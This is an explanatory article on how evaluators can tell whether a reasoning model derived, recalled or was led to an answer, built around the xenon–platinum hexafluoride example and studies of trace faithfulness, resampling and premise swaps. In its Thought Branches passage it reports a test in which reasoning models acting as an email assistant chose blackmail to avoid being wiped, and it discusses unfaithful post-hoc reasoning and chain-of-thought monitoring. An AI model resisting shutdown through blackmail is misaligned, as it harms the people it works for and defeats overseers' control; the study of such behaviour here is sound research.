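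Evaluators could test for priming by supplying facts that are related to the answer but don't support it. For xenon, these might include its discovery in 1898 and its use in lamps. If such facts helped the model as much as the ionisation energies did, priming would be a better explanation than derivation. If only the ionisation energies helped, derivation would be more plausible, but accounts of Bartlett's discovery mention those energies, so they might just be better at triggering the memory.

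False statements in a trace also don't reliably show where the answer came from, because a false premise can spoil a derivation and a false related fact can spoil recall. Gekhman and colleagues checked the facts in each trace with a web search. On the first set of questions, 41.4% of traces whose facts were all correct led to the right answer, compared with 26.4% of traces with at least one false fact. On the second set, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Part of the difference arose because harder questions produced more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller difference remained when the researchers compared traces for the same question.

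### Stored and unstored facts

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, measured how much reasoning helps when a model has stored a fact and when it hasn't. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original article up to the point where the answer appears and asked it to continue, or replaced the last sentence with a direct question. The model had to answer without a reasoning trace, because with one it might infer a fact it hadn't stored. Each model made eight attempts, and they treated a fact as stored if more than half of the model's gradable answers to either version were right.

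They then asked the model four questions about the fact without giving it the article. The answer to two of them was the second item in the statement, such as where the band Oasis played its first gig. The answer to the other two was the first item, such as which band first played at that club. They counted a model as knowing the fact only if it passed all four.

By this test, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall about a quarter to a third of them. Among facts that models didn't know without reasoning, reasoning models recovered 40% to 65% of the stored ones and 5% to 20% of the others (a figure caption gives 5% to 15%). Reasoning helped most with rare facts and with questions that reversed the order of the original statement.

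A model may have recalled an answer even if it gives that answer only when it reasons. Suppose an evaluator thinks it equally likely that the model has stored a fact and that it hasn't, and the model then fails without reasoning but succeeds with it. At these rates, the success is between 2 times (40/20) and 13 times (65/5) as likely if the fact was stored, so the probability that it was stored rises from 50% to between 67% and 93%.

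Those figures would probably be too high for xenon. Calderon and colleagues chose facts that are hard to guess and don't take several steps to infer, so a model without the stored fact had little to reason from. A filtered model could succeed more often on xenon because the fact follows from common chemistry. Evaluators could measure this directly by comparing how much reasoning helps a model trained without the statements and a model trained with them.

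Evaluators would also have to adapt the storage test. They rarely know which passage got past the filter, so they would have to use a published account of Bartlett's experiment. That account might give the oxygen reaction and ionisation energies just before the missing word, which would let the model guess xenon without having stored the fact. The model may also have learned the fact from a differently worded passage and fail to complete this one. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem. When a model seems not to have stored a fact but answers correctly after reasoning, it may have inferred the fact, or the storage test may have missed it.

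### Tracing memorization token by token

A reasoning trace may combine recalled phrases with new reasoning, so a single score for the whole text can fail to show which parts were recalled. In *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) score each token instead. At each position, they take the 20 tokens to which the model assigns the highest probability and compare the model's ranking of them with how often each appears in a related context in the training data.

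The comparison uses Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match exactly and around 0 when they are unrelated. Li and colleagues calculate it for three kinds of context:

- The local score counts how often each candidate follows the words immediately before it.
- The mid-range score counts how often it appears with influential words from earlier in the model's answer.
- The long-range score counts how often it appears with influential words from the question.

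In one example, a model was asked to count how many times a fruit's name appeared in a list, and it wrongly wrote that the name appeared 5 times. The local score for the token "5" was 0.81, while the other two scores were 0.24 and 0.03. The phrase "appearing 5" is common in the training data, so the model may have followed a familiar phrase instead of counting.

Li and colleagues tested OLMo 2, whose training data is searchable, on mathematics, counting and capitalising titles. Local context had the highest score for 44% to 67% of the wrong tokens, depending on the task. Within a faulty step, the highest-scoring token was wrong 31% of the time, about twice the rate for a token picked at random.

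On ordinary versions of the tasks, however, correct steps had higher scores than incorrect ones. Incorrect steps scored higher on unusual versions, which had rarer items or number formats. Familiar phrases seem to help a model when they fit the problem and lead to errors when they don't.

The method is poorly suited to testing whether a model recalled a rare fact. If the filter left one sentence stating that platinum hexafluoride oxidises xenon, the count for "xenon" after that phrase might be 1 and the counts for most other candidates 0, so the ranking would have many ties and reveal little. A high correlation also doesn't prove that the model used the counted passages, because what makes a phrase correct often also makes it common.

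Developers may get more from searching the training data for unusual phrases in the trace. If the model writes that a yellow-orange solid formed at once when Bartlett let the gases mix, they can search for that wording and read any matching passages. A match would give them a specific source to test by retraining. Recall is still possible without a match.

### When a model has to write its reasoning down

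METR, which evaluates AI systems, argues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that researchers have concluded too much from unfaithful traces. METR examines whether traces contain enough information for monitoring, even if they don't contain everything. It suggests treating a trace as a scratchpad that a model uses for memory and planning, rather than as an account of its thoughts.

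METR tested this by giving models clues to questions they couldn't otherwise answer. METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) states that when a model needed its reasoning trace to use a clue, the trace almost always contained enough information for an automated monitor to detect that the model had used it. The monitors were also more reliable at detecting complex reasoning. The earlier hint experiments are consistent with this, because a model can adopt a professor's suggested answer without writing any intermediate steps.

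*Unspoken Hints* (2025) also found that a hint's complexity affects whether models mention it. Models often used a plain answer from the prompt without mentioning it, but were more likely to mention a hint written as an equation. If they had to work something out from the hint, some of that work tended to appear in the trace.

A model that has stored a short withheld fact, such as "Xenon reacts with platinum hexafluoride", may need no intermediate steps to state it. If the model still answers correctly with reasoning turned off, it didn't need to write out its reasoning, and METR's result gives evaluators no reason to expect a written trace to show where the answer came from.

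If a model succeeds only with reasoning on, evaluators still have to work out why it needed the trace. Gekhman and colleagues describe a question about the year an inventor entered a hall of fame. Gemini 2.5 Flash needed reasoning to get the year right, but its trace only restated the question and planned a web search the model couldn't perform. The model also got the year right with filler text of similar length instead. It needed the extra computation, but the trace didn't show where the answer came from. METR's condition is therefore more useful if the model needs the trace to hold intermediate results, and not just for extra computation.

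A full derivation of the xenon fact comes closer to meeting that condition because it takes several steps, and experiments by Balesni and colleagues suggest that models have trouble combining some facts without writing them down. But if the prompt mentions xenon alongside oxygen, the model needs only a short inference, which it may make without writing it down. Written reasoning should therefore be most informative when the prompt is neutral and the answer requires several results that the model can't retrieve together.

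### Signs in a trace

Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that traces are more useful for finding bad reasoning than for certifying good reasoning. Similarly, each of the signs below can make one explanation of where an answer came from more likely, but a model can produce any of them for other reasons.

| Sign | What a reader can fairly infer | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| "I recall that Bartlett made this compound" | Recall is more likely, and there is a claim to search for | The phrase is a habit, or the model invented the memory |
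| The answer comes before its grounds | The later steps probably didn't produce that first statement | The model inferred it silently, or proposed it as a guess to test |
| The conclusion doesn't depend on some of the steps | Those steps aren't part of the stated argument | They helped the model remember, or checked another possibility |
| Details that the premises can't supply | The model recalled them or got them from the prompt | The model invented them or guessed correctly |
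| False starts | The model considered more than one route in the trace | It was searching for a memory, or imitating a worked solution |
| A corrected error | The correction may have affected the answer | The model already had the answer and changed a step to fit it |

*FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) distinguishes two faults behind several of these signs. In post-hoc reasoning, the model builds steps to justify an answer it has already chosen. In a spurious chain, the steps look coherent but have no causal connection to the question or the answer. An early answer suggests post-hoc reasoning and unused steps suggest a spurious chain, but neither sign is conclusive. For example, a model might propose xenon in its first sentence, then keep that answer only because the ionisation energies support it.

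Accurate details that the reasoning doesn't explain, such as the date of Bartlett's experiment, are usually the most useful sign of where the answer came from. If they weren't in the prompt, the model has probably read about the experiment, though it may not have used what it read to answer the question. Evaluators should check the details, because an invented date isn't evidence of what was in the training data.

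False starts don't prove that a model derived its answer, because Gekhman and colleagues found that models also list candidate answers when they are trying to recall a fact. Even a convincing correction can come from a historical account. Suppose a model first rules out the noble gases because helium is so hard to ionise, then reverses that conclusion because xenon is much easier to ionise. The model could have corrected its own reasoning. But Bartlett took the same steps, so a model trained on an account of his work could reproduce his mistake along with his discovery.

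## Does the answer change when the steps or premises are changed?

Evaluators can test whether an answer depends on a reasoning step by changing that step and letting the model continue. If the answer stays the same however they change the written reasoning, that reasoning probably didn't produce it. They can also change the premises in the question. If they have access to the model's internal computation, they can change partial results that the model never writes down.

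### Cutting and corrupting a trace

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, proposed an early set of these tests. They used a 175-billion-parameter model and eight multiple-choice benchmarks. The model reasoned in writing only because the prompt told it to, and its traces averaged four sentences. The researchers altered the traces in four ways:

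- They cut the trace off after each sentence and asked for an answer straight away.
- They had a language model rewrite one sentence so that it contained a mistake, then let the original model continue from there.
- They had a language model reword the start of the trace without seeing the question, and again let the original model continue.
- They replaced the whole trace with rows of dots.

The score for the first two tests is roughly the share of answers that changed, averaged over all the places where the trace was cut or altered. A score of 0 means the answer never changed. The table shows five of the eight benchmarks.

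| Benchmark | Score for cutting | Score for inserted mistakes | Accuracy gained by reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 15.3 points |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 3.8 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | −4.7 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.8 |

The trace changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on the algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on the easy science questions. Accuracy gains were a poor guide to how much the answers depended on the trace. On LogiQA, the answers depended quite heavily on the traces but were hardly more accurate. An evaluator therefore can't tell whether a model uses its trace just by checking whether reasoning raises its score.

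Rewording the traces made little difference to accuracy, so the benefit didn't come from their exact wording. The dots gave no benefit, though Gekhman and colleagues found that meaningless filler helped a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. In a later version of the test, Zaman and Srivastava replaced the whole trace with just three dots and counted the trace as faithful if the answer changed. That rule checks only whether the trace caused the answer, not whether it is complete.

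Larger models depended less on their traces. On seven of the eight benchmarks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. On addition problems, dependence also fell as the models got bigger or the sums got easier. A model that can already answer a question depends little on its trace, so a strong model may name xenon however early the evaluators cut the trace short.

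For a withheld fact, inserting a mistake into the reasoning is more informative than deleting a step. Suppose a trace compares the ionisation energies of xenon and the oxygen molecule and then concludes that xenon should react. If evaluators delete the comparison and the model fails, they can't tell whether it lost a premise or only a cue for recalling Bartlett's experiment. If they instead change the comparison to "Xenon's first ionisation energy is about 15.8 eV, far above that of the oxygen molecule," the cue probably remains, because the sentence mentions the same substances and property. The model should then still conclude that xenon reacts if it recalled the answer, but predict no reaction if it derived it.

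Evaluators also have to read what the model writes next, because it may correct the mistake. A correction shows that the model remembers xenon's ionisation energy, which the filter was not meant to remove, so it isn't evidence that the model remembers the reaction.

### Resampling one sentence

Cutting a trace short can make an important early step look irrelevant. A model may reliably write a necessary calculation late in its trace, and answer wrongly whenever it is cut off before that point. The earlier sentences then seem to have no effect, even if one of them led the model to choose the right method.

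Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, avoid this by letting the model finish. For each sentence S in a trace, they generate 100 continuations that include the sentence and 100 in which the model writes something else in its place. They discard replacements that mean nearly the same as the original. The importance of the sentence is the difference between the two sets of final answers, measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence:

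importance(S) = Σ p(a) · log( p(a) / q(a) )

Here p(a) is the share of continuations that end in answer a without the sentence, q(a) is the share with it, and the sum runs over all answers. Suppose 90% of continuations end in the answer that xenon reacts when the sentence is included, and 40% do when it is removed. With natural logarithms, the sentence's importance is about 0.75. If removing the sentence only lowers the share from 90% to 88%, its importance is about 0.002.

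In one of their examples, a model has to say how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit normally takes four binary digits, so the model initially works towards 20. In its thirteenth sentence, it decides to convert the number to decimal instead. That gives 419,430, which takes 19 binary digits, the correct answer. Resampling showed that the chance of a correct answer rose sharply at this sentence, but forcing the model to answer immediately did not reveal the sentence's role.

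Sentences that set a plan or expressed doubt generally mattered more than sentences that stated facts or did calculations. By analogy, the sentence in a xenon trace that proposes comparing ionisation energies may matter more than the one that gives the figures. But Bogdan and colleagues call their work preliminary. Most of it used one 14-billion-parameter model and 20 traces, all from maths problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. They also acknowledge that their method doesn't fully handle answers that a model can reach by more than one route. If a model can both recall the xenon fact and derive it, replacing any one sentence may change very little.

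A model may also write the removed idea again a few sentences later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore resample repeatedly until the idea no longer appears anywhere in the trace. They call the number of attempts this takes the idea's resilience. They then measure how much the answers change when the idea is absent.

In one test of the method, an AI email assistant learns that a company is about to wipe it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Four reasoning models sometimes chose blackmail, and their traces included statements about their own survival. Removing these statements took only about one to four attempts and had an effect of just 0.001 to 0.003 on the same scale, so a model's trace can include a reason that had almost no influence on its decision. Sentences containing plans for the blackmail had more effect.

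Evaluators could use this method to remove every comparison of ionisation energies from a xenon trace. If the model still predicts the reaction just as often, it didn't need the comparison. It might have recalled the answer, or it might have another argument, which may appear in the resampled traces.

Macar and colleagues also found that models can react differently to sentences researchers write than to sentences the models could plausibly have written themselves. In the blackmail scenario, handwritten sentences that expressed doubt or raised ethical concerns barely changed the decision. When the researchers instead resampled until the model produced such a sentence itself, some types of sentence reduced blackmail by up to 100%. The models ignored 24.5% of the handwritten sentences and 11.4% of the resampled ones.

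On maths problems the pattern was reversed, and the models ignored 9.2% of handwritten sentences and 32.3% of resampled ones. A chemistry argument is probably more like a maths problem than a decision about blackmail, so a handwritten mistake about xenon is a reasonable test. But if the model ignores it, evaluators should also try resampling until the model misstates the ionisation energy by itself.

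Resampling can also show where in a trace a leading prompt had its effect. Macar and colleagues took traces that a model had written after seeing a professor's wrong suggestion but that didn't mention the suggestion. They copied the first sentence of each trace, then the first two, and so on, into a prompt without the suggestion, and had the model continue from there. As they copied more sentences, the share of answers that matched the suggestion usually rose gradually instead of jumping at one sentence. If a question steered a model towards xenon, its effect is therefore probably spread over several sentences of the trace.

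### Swapping xenon and argon

Evaluators can also change the problem instead of the trace. Nwadike and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Mirzadeh and colleagues replaced a fixed set of school maths problems with many controlled variants, so that remembered answers would help less. A premise swap goes further by changing a premise so that sound reasoning no longer leads to the remembered answer.

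For the xenon fact, evaluators can exchange the ionisation energies of xenon and argon. The prompt states that platinum hexafluoride takes an electron from the oxygen molecule, whose ionisation energy is 12.07 eV. It then gives 15.76 eV for xenon and 12.13 eV for argon, swapping their true values. It tells the model to treat the values as correct and asks which of the two gases, if either, platinum hexafluoride would oxidise.

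The earlier formula for the energy change, ΔH = I − E − U, gives the expected answer. An ionisation energy of 15.76 eV is about 1521 kJ/mol. With the measured value of about 845 kJ/mol for E and Bartlett's estimate of 458 for the xenon crystal, the change for xenon becomes

ΔH = 1521 − 845 − 458 = +218 kJ/mol

so xenon should not react. Argon's value becomes 1170. Its ions are smaller than xenon's, which strengthens the crystal, so U is at least 458 and ΔH is −133 or lower. Sound reasoning now predicts that argon reacts and xenon doesn't.

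A fuller test uses four versions of the question. In two of them the gases have invented names, such as "velline" for xenon and "ostrane" for argon.

| Names | Ionisation energies | Answer that follows the numbers | Answer that follows the familiar name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | Real | Xenon | Xenon |
| Real | Swapped | Argon | Xenon |
| Invented | Real | Velline | No familiar name to follow |
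| Invented | Swapped | Ostrane | No familiar name to follow |

Suppose a model names xenon in 90 of 100 runs of the first version and argon in 2. In the second version, with the values swapped, it names argon in 60 runs and xenon in 30. The share of argon answers has risen by 58 percentage points, so the values clearly affect the answer. With the invented names, the model picks the gas with the lower value in 85 of 100 runs. It can therefore usually make the inference, and the real names seem to bias it towards xenon. If it had still named xenon in 88 runs after the swap, evaluators could conclude that the values had very little effect on its answer.

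Some of the 30 remaining xenon answers may not be recall. Ionisation energy normally falls from the lighter noble gases to the heavier ones, so a model that has learned this trend could reasonably treat the prompt's two values as swapped, correct them without saying so, and then derive xenon by sound reasoning. Other models may detect the conflict and refuse to choose. Evaluators can look for such objections in the traces, but the versions with invented names are a better control because they don't contradict anything the model has learned about a real gas.

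The prompt has to rename platinum hexafluoride and the oxygen molecule as well as the gases, since either of those names could lead the model to recall Bartlett's work. The figures 12.07 and 12.13 might do the same, much as a familiar expression revealed relativity in the experiment with renamed theories. Multiplying every energy by 1.4 removes this clue. The three values become 16.90, 16.98 and 22.06 eV, and ΔH keeps its sign because all its terms grow by the same factor.

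A model could also pass the swap without any chemistry, by choosing the gas whose ionisation energy is closest to oxygen's. To catch this, evaluators can use invented names with the original values of 12.13 and 15.76 eV, and state that the reagent oxidises a molecule with an ionisation energy of 16.5 eV. By the same reasoning as before, a reagent that strong should oxidise both gases, but a model that only matches numbers would pick just the one at 15.76 eV. A second control is to exchange the boiling points of the two gases, which shouldn't affect the answer. If it does, the model is reacting to any change in the prompt.

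Passing all these tests shows that the model can derive the answer from the values, but not that it did so when it first named xenon. The model has to reason about velline and ostrane because it can't recall the answer, but it may still rely on memory whenever the word "xenon" appears.

### Invented worlds and altered laws

In *SynthWorlds*, Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of renaming on a much larger scale. They took 161,000 connected facts from Wikidata, a public database, and had language models turn them into two matching collections of more than 6,000 documents. One collection uses the real names. In the other, Geoffrey Hinton becomes Caleb Ardent, Toronto becomes Metrovale, and the University of Toronto becomes the University of Metrovale. Dates also change, but the relations between the facts stay the same, as does general knowledge, such as that hospitals have doctors.

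They wrote 1,200 pairs of questions that require combining two to four facts and tested six models, including GPT-5-mini and Kimi K2 Thinking. The difference between the two worlds is the knowledge advantage gap:

gap = (score in the real world) − (score in the renamed world)

Without any documents, the models scored about 20 out of 100 in the real world and almost 0 in the renamed one. The score measures how well the words of an answer match the correct one. When the researchers gave the models all the relevant documents, mixed with some irrelevant ones, the gap closed, and some models did better in the renamed world. Gu and colleagues suggest that those models did better because remembered facts no longer distracted them. This is encouraging for the xenon test because it suggests that unfamiliar names don't in themselves make a problem harder to reason about.

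The results differed when the models had to find the documents. With a single search before answering, the gap grew by 4.0 points for GPT-5-mini and 1.3 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash. When the models could alternate between searching and reasoning, it shrank by 5.2 and 10.3 points compared with having no documents. The search system found fewer relevant documents in the renamed world, which accounts for much of the remaining gap. A model can therefore do worse after a renaming for reasons unrelated to memorization.

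In a second task, the models had to get from one page to another by following links. When they could see only the links, they succeeded 20 to 30 percentage points more often in the real world. In the real world, GPT-5-mini's traces included something it had not yet seen on any page in 48% of steps, and Gemini's in 60%. For example, one model reasoned that a page about Ghent would probably lead towards Brussels because Ghent is in Belgium. When the models could also read the pages, they still used memory but relied on it less, and the figures fell to 35% for GPT-5-mini and 15% for Gemini.

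Renaming removes facts about particular people and places but keeps the laws of nature the same. *NewtonBench*, by Zheng, Tam and colleagues (2026), changes those laws. According to *Model Discovery Agent* (2026), it contains 324 tasks from 12 areas of physics, each built by modifying a standard law while keeping its units consistent. For example, gravity might weaken with the cube of the distance instead of the square. Each area has 27 tasks, one for each combination of three levels of equation difficulty, three versions of the law and three levels of complexity in the surrounding system, according to *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026).

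The model has to find the altered law by experiment. *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) explains that the model chooses values for the variables, receives the result, and repeats this until it has used a fixed number of queries. A second language model then judges whether the proposed equation is equivalent to the hidden one, ignoring the values of constants, so a model that recites the textbook law fails even if it argues for it well.

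*DiscoverPhysics* (2026) objects that interactive physics tests typically present standard laws with changed parameters and tell the model which variables matter. A model can then start from the law it remembers and make small changes, which is easier than thinking of a new kind of law. *DiscoverPhysics* instead uses invented force laws. The model places test particles in a simulated world, watches how they move and revises its hypothesis.

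*Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) uses a first simulated scene with ordinary physics as a control for the next 14, each of which changes one law. A model that does well in the ordinary scene and badly in the altered ones may be relying on remembered physics. A model that does badly in all of them may be unable to experiment.

A model may also fail in an invented world for other reasons. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) found that current models have some ability to discover laws but don't do so reliably, and that they don't consistently choose the best law among the candidates they have produced. A model that fails may therefore have derived the right law and then submitted a different one. Success is evidence of a general ability, which makes it more plausible that the same model could derive the xenon fact, but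 it is little evidence of how the model answered a question about xenon.

### Changing a step inside the model

If the original question gave no ionisation energies, the model had to supply them from memory, so the prompt contains no premise to change. Researchers with access to the model's internals can try to change the premise there instead.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic describe an experiment of this kind in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They asked a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The model can reach "Austin" by first working out that the state is Texas and then recalling its capital, even though "Texas" appears in neither the question nor the answer. The researchers found patterns of internal activity that represented Texas. When they replaced these with the patterns for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

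Changing the model's representation of Texas led it to answer with the capital of California. That shouldn't have happened if the model had only memorised "Austin" as the answer to questions about the state containing Dallas. The experiment is good evidence that the model used the state as an intermediate step, although it still recalled each of the two facts it combined.

In a similar test for xenon, evaluators would ask the model the neutral question about platinum hexafluoride, find the internal patterns that represent how easily xenon gives up an electron, and replace them with argon's. If the model then stopped predicting a reaction, it was probably using that property. They could conclude much less from an unchanged prediction, because current tools capture only part of a model's computation and the information may also exist somewhere they didn't look. The patterns for a number or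 a chemical tendency may also be harder to isolate than those for a state. If the evaluators accidentally replaced everything the model represents about xenon, a recalled answer would change too, so they would have to check that the altered model could still give other facts about xenon, such as its use in lamps.

Other researchers have looked for a general internal sign of whether a model is reasoning or recalling. At each layer, a model represents its input as a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions. According to Nabi's *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026), Hong and colleagues reported in 2025 that a single direction in this space separates inputs that call for reasoning from those that call for memorised knowledge. If this separation were reliable, evaluators could measure where a xenon question falls along that direction.

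Nabi tested the idea on Qwen3-0.6B, a small model from Alibaba, with 200 maths problems and 200 factual questions of similar length. The simplest way to find the direction is to subtract averages:

d = (average representation of the maths problems) − (average representation of the factual questions)

Sorting the questions into the two groups by their position along d was 99.75% accurate. A classifier that could use all 1,024 dimensions did no better, so one direction was enough to tell the groups apart for these questions.

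However, a classifier that only counted the words in each question reached 96%. Maths problems and trivia questions use different vocabulary, and the direction may largely reflect that. Nabi also took the measurements at the last token of the prompt, before the model had started to answer, so they indicate what kind of question the model received, not how it found the answer. A question about xenon could look like a factual question even if the model worked the answer out.

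The direction also changed when the model was trained further. Nabi calculated it separately for the original model and for a public version that had gone through reinforcement learning on maths problems. The average cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.453. Identical directions would have a similarity of 1, and unrelated directions in a space this large would usually have one close to 0, so the old direction was still related to the new one but was no longer the right one to use. The new direction still separated the two groups almost perfectly. Developers who wanted to use such a measure would therefore have to recalculate it after each stage of training.

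Nabi makes no causal claim, because the study didn't change the representations to see whether the answers changed. The study also covers only one small model. A more relevant test would use questions that are worded alike but differ in where the answer comes from. Developers could plant invented facts in the training data, stating half of them outright and giving only the premises for the other half. They could then look for a direction in the model's internal state that separates correct answers about the stated facts from those about the implied ones, and check it on facts not used to find it. If they found one, they could shift the internal state along it and see whether the model became better at recalling the stated facts and worse at inferring the implied ones, or the reverse.

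## How should a single answer be judged?

No test described so far rules out all but one explanation on its own, so judging an answer requires combining several results. Public arguments about what AI systems have discovered usually begin with much less evidence. The three disputes below were about whether a system had worked out a result, remembered it or been given it, although developers had not filtered the result out of the model's training data in any of them.

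### Three public disputes

Google's AI co-scientist is a group of cooperating Gemini-based agents that, according to Google DeepMind (2026), generate, debate and refine hypotheses. In 2025, José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London asked it how one type of phage satellite reaches so many species of bacteria. Phage satellites are pieces of DNA that spread between bacteria using parts taken from phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. The team had already concluded that this type takes tails from different phages, and Live Science's *Google's AI 'co-scientist' cracked 10-year superbug problem in just 2 days* reports that the system gave the same answer to a short prompt. According to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *AI Cracks Superbug Problem In Two Days That Took Scientists Years*, the team had neither published the hypothesis nor shared it with anyone.

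The system is therefore unlikely to have recalled the finished hypothesis. But it had been given a 2023 paper in which the same team described how these satellites take phage tails. The researchers then thought a satellite could take tails only from phages infecting the same cell. They later found that it can also pick up loose tails outside cells. The system may have reached the right answer partly by overlooking the assumption that had held the researchers back. Penadés has said that everything the system needed was already published in separate pieces, and that the system put them together. Under the definition used here, that would still be derivation, though from premises that someone had selected.

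The team could have measured how much the paper contributed by running the same prompt without it. They could also have given the prompt and the paper to a microbiologist from another group. If that person had suggested loose tails straight away, most of the credit would belong to the paper. In Imperial College London's *Google’s AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers*, Penadés explains that the team deliberately chose questions it had already investigated. This gave them a known answer to compare with the system's, but the people writing the prompt also knew the answer it should produce.

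The second dispute, in October 2025, concerned problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Kevin Weil, then an OpenAI executive, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that listed them as open, replied that "open" meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing solutions in the mathematical literature, and Weil deleted his post. Anyone with a log of the pages GPT-5 had opened could have found this out before the announcement. A model that reads a solution during a search hasn't derived it, although finding forgotten papers is useful.

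The third dispute is still open. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (2026) reports that Claude agents found a system called ART "with only high-level direction from our scientists". ART occurs in phages and is built around a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. A second gene and a series of repeated DNA sequences lie next to the enzyme's gene. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* notes that earlier studies had identified the enzyme. Anthropic claims that Claude appeared to be the first to recognise key features of the wider system.

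Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who recently completed a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, says his unpublished research describes essentially the same finding. According to elDiarioAR's *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le robó sus ideas*, his team identified the sequences in 2022 and named them "jumbotrons". The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that the team had been sharing its research with Claude. Mestre says Claude had access to his thesis manuscript, the laboratory's shared folders and his emails with collaborators.

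Mestre doesn't claim to have proof that Anthropic used this material. In Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, he suggests that either information about his work reached the model through training, or Anthropic's search involved much more prior knowledge and human direction than the announcement suggested. He considers the second explanation more plausible.

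Anthropic's account suggests little human direction. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, the company said its researchers only wrote the initial instructions and did the laboratory experiments. SMARTmania's *Claude prošel miliardy genetických záznamů a našel ve virech něco* says the instructions told the agents to look for undescribed genes beside reverse transcriptases but didn't mention DNA repeats. One agent sent another to examine the DNA just before an unusual group of these genes. The second agent loaded the sequence as plain text and noticed the repeats by reading it.

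If that account is right, the agent didn't need to remember the repeats, because it could see them. It's still unclear why the agents looked there. The instructions, the database and the complete logs would show whether anyone had narrowed the search beforehand. Anthropic could test whether training had an effect by repeating the search with a model trained before Mestre began sharing his work with Claude. If that model picked out the same region about as often, his drafts weren't necessary for the discovery, but a lower rate might only mean that the older model was weaker.

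Anthropic could also search its training data for passages from Mestre's drafts. This would be more reliable than most searches for a withheld fact, because he has the exact wording. Searching for "jumbotron" alone would mostly return pages about stadium screens. A matching passage would show that Claude had been trained on the work, though not that the work had influenced the search.

Two groups can also reach the same result independently. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, mentioned a Stanford team that had independently described a comparable but distinct system. This makes it more believable that several groups could reach similar findings from public DNA data, but it doesn't show how Claude reached this one.

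### Combining the evidence

Bayes' rule is a way of combining several uncertain results. Evaluators start with a prior, which is the probability they give each explanation before testing. For each test, they then estimate the likelihood, which is how probable the observed result would be if that explanation were true. The updated probability, called the posterior, is

posterior = (prior × likelihoods) / (sum of the same product over all the explanations)

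Suppose a filtered model has said that xenon reacts with platinum hexafluoride, in reply to a question that mentioned both substances. The evaluators give recall a prior of 0.6, because many texts describe Bartlett's experiment and the filter may have missed one. They give the prompt 0.3 and derivation 0.1. They then get three results:

- The model still gives the answer when the question is neutral.
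- When they swap the premises, its answer follows the new premises.
- A targeted search of the training data finds no statement of the fact.

All the numbers here are illustrative and don't come from an experiment.

| | Recall | Derivation | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Likelihood of the neutral-prompt result | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Likelihood of the premise-swap result | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
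| Likelihood of the search result | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Product | 0.00300 | 0.03325 | 0.00285 |
| Posterior | 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.07 |

The neutral prompt alone raises the probability of recall from 0.6 to 0.82, because it is strong evidence against the prompt having led the model to the answer but doesn't distinguish recall from derivation. After the premise swap, recall and derivation are almost equally probable, at 0.44 and 0.51. The search then separates them. Its likelihood of 0.1 under recall means that if the model had learned the fact from residual text, the search would have missed all of that text one time in ten.

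The result depends on the starting assumptions. The table below changes one at a time.

| Assumption | Recall | Derivation | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.07 |
| Prior for derivation 0.3 (recall 0.47, prompt 0.23) | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.02 |
| Prior for derivation 0.01 (recall 0.66, prompt 0.33) | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| Search misses the residual text half the time | 0.29 | 0.65 | 0.06 |
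| Search misses it 8 times in 10 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.05 |

Someone who initially gives derivation a 1% chance therefore ends up considering derivation, recall and leading almost equally probable, even though every test went the way derivation predicts. Two evaluators with different priors can agree on every test result and still disagree about how the model reached its answer. Reporting the likelihoods separately lets readers apply their own priors.

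### Why the result may be too confident

The least certain number in the example is the 0.1 probability of a model following the swapped premises after recalling the fact. A strong model may pass the swap even if it recalled its first answer. If it would do so 60% of the time, whether that answer came from memory or the prompt, the premise swap provides very little evidence, and the posteriors become 0.30 for recall, 0.56 for derivation and 0.14 for the prompt.

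Multiplying the likelihoods also assumes that the tests are independent once we know which explanation is true. Suppose the developers run a second, equally reliable search that also finds nothing. The probability of recall falls from 0.08 to below 0.01 if the two searches make unrelated mistakes, but stays at 0.08 if they miss the same documents. The same problem arises with ten rewordings of one neutral prompt. Evaluators can use them to measure how reliably the model gives the answer, but shouldn't count them as ten separate pieces of evidence against recall.

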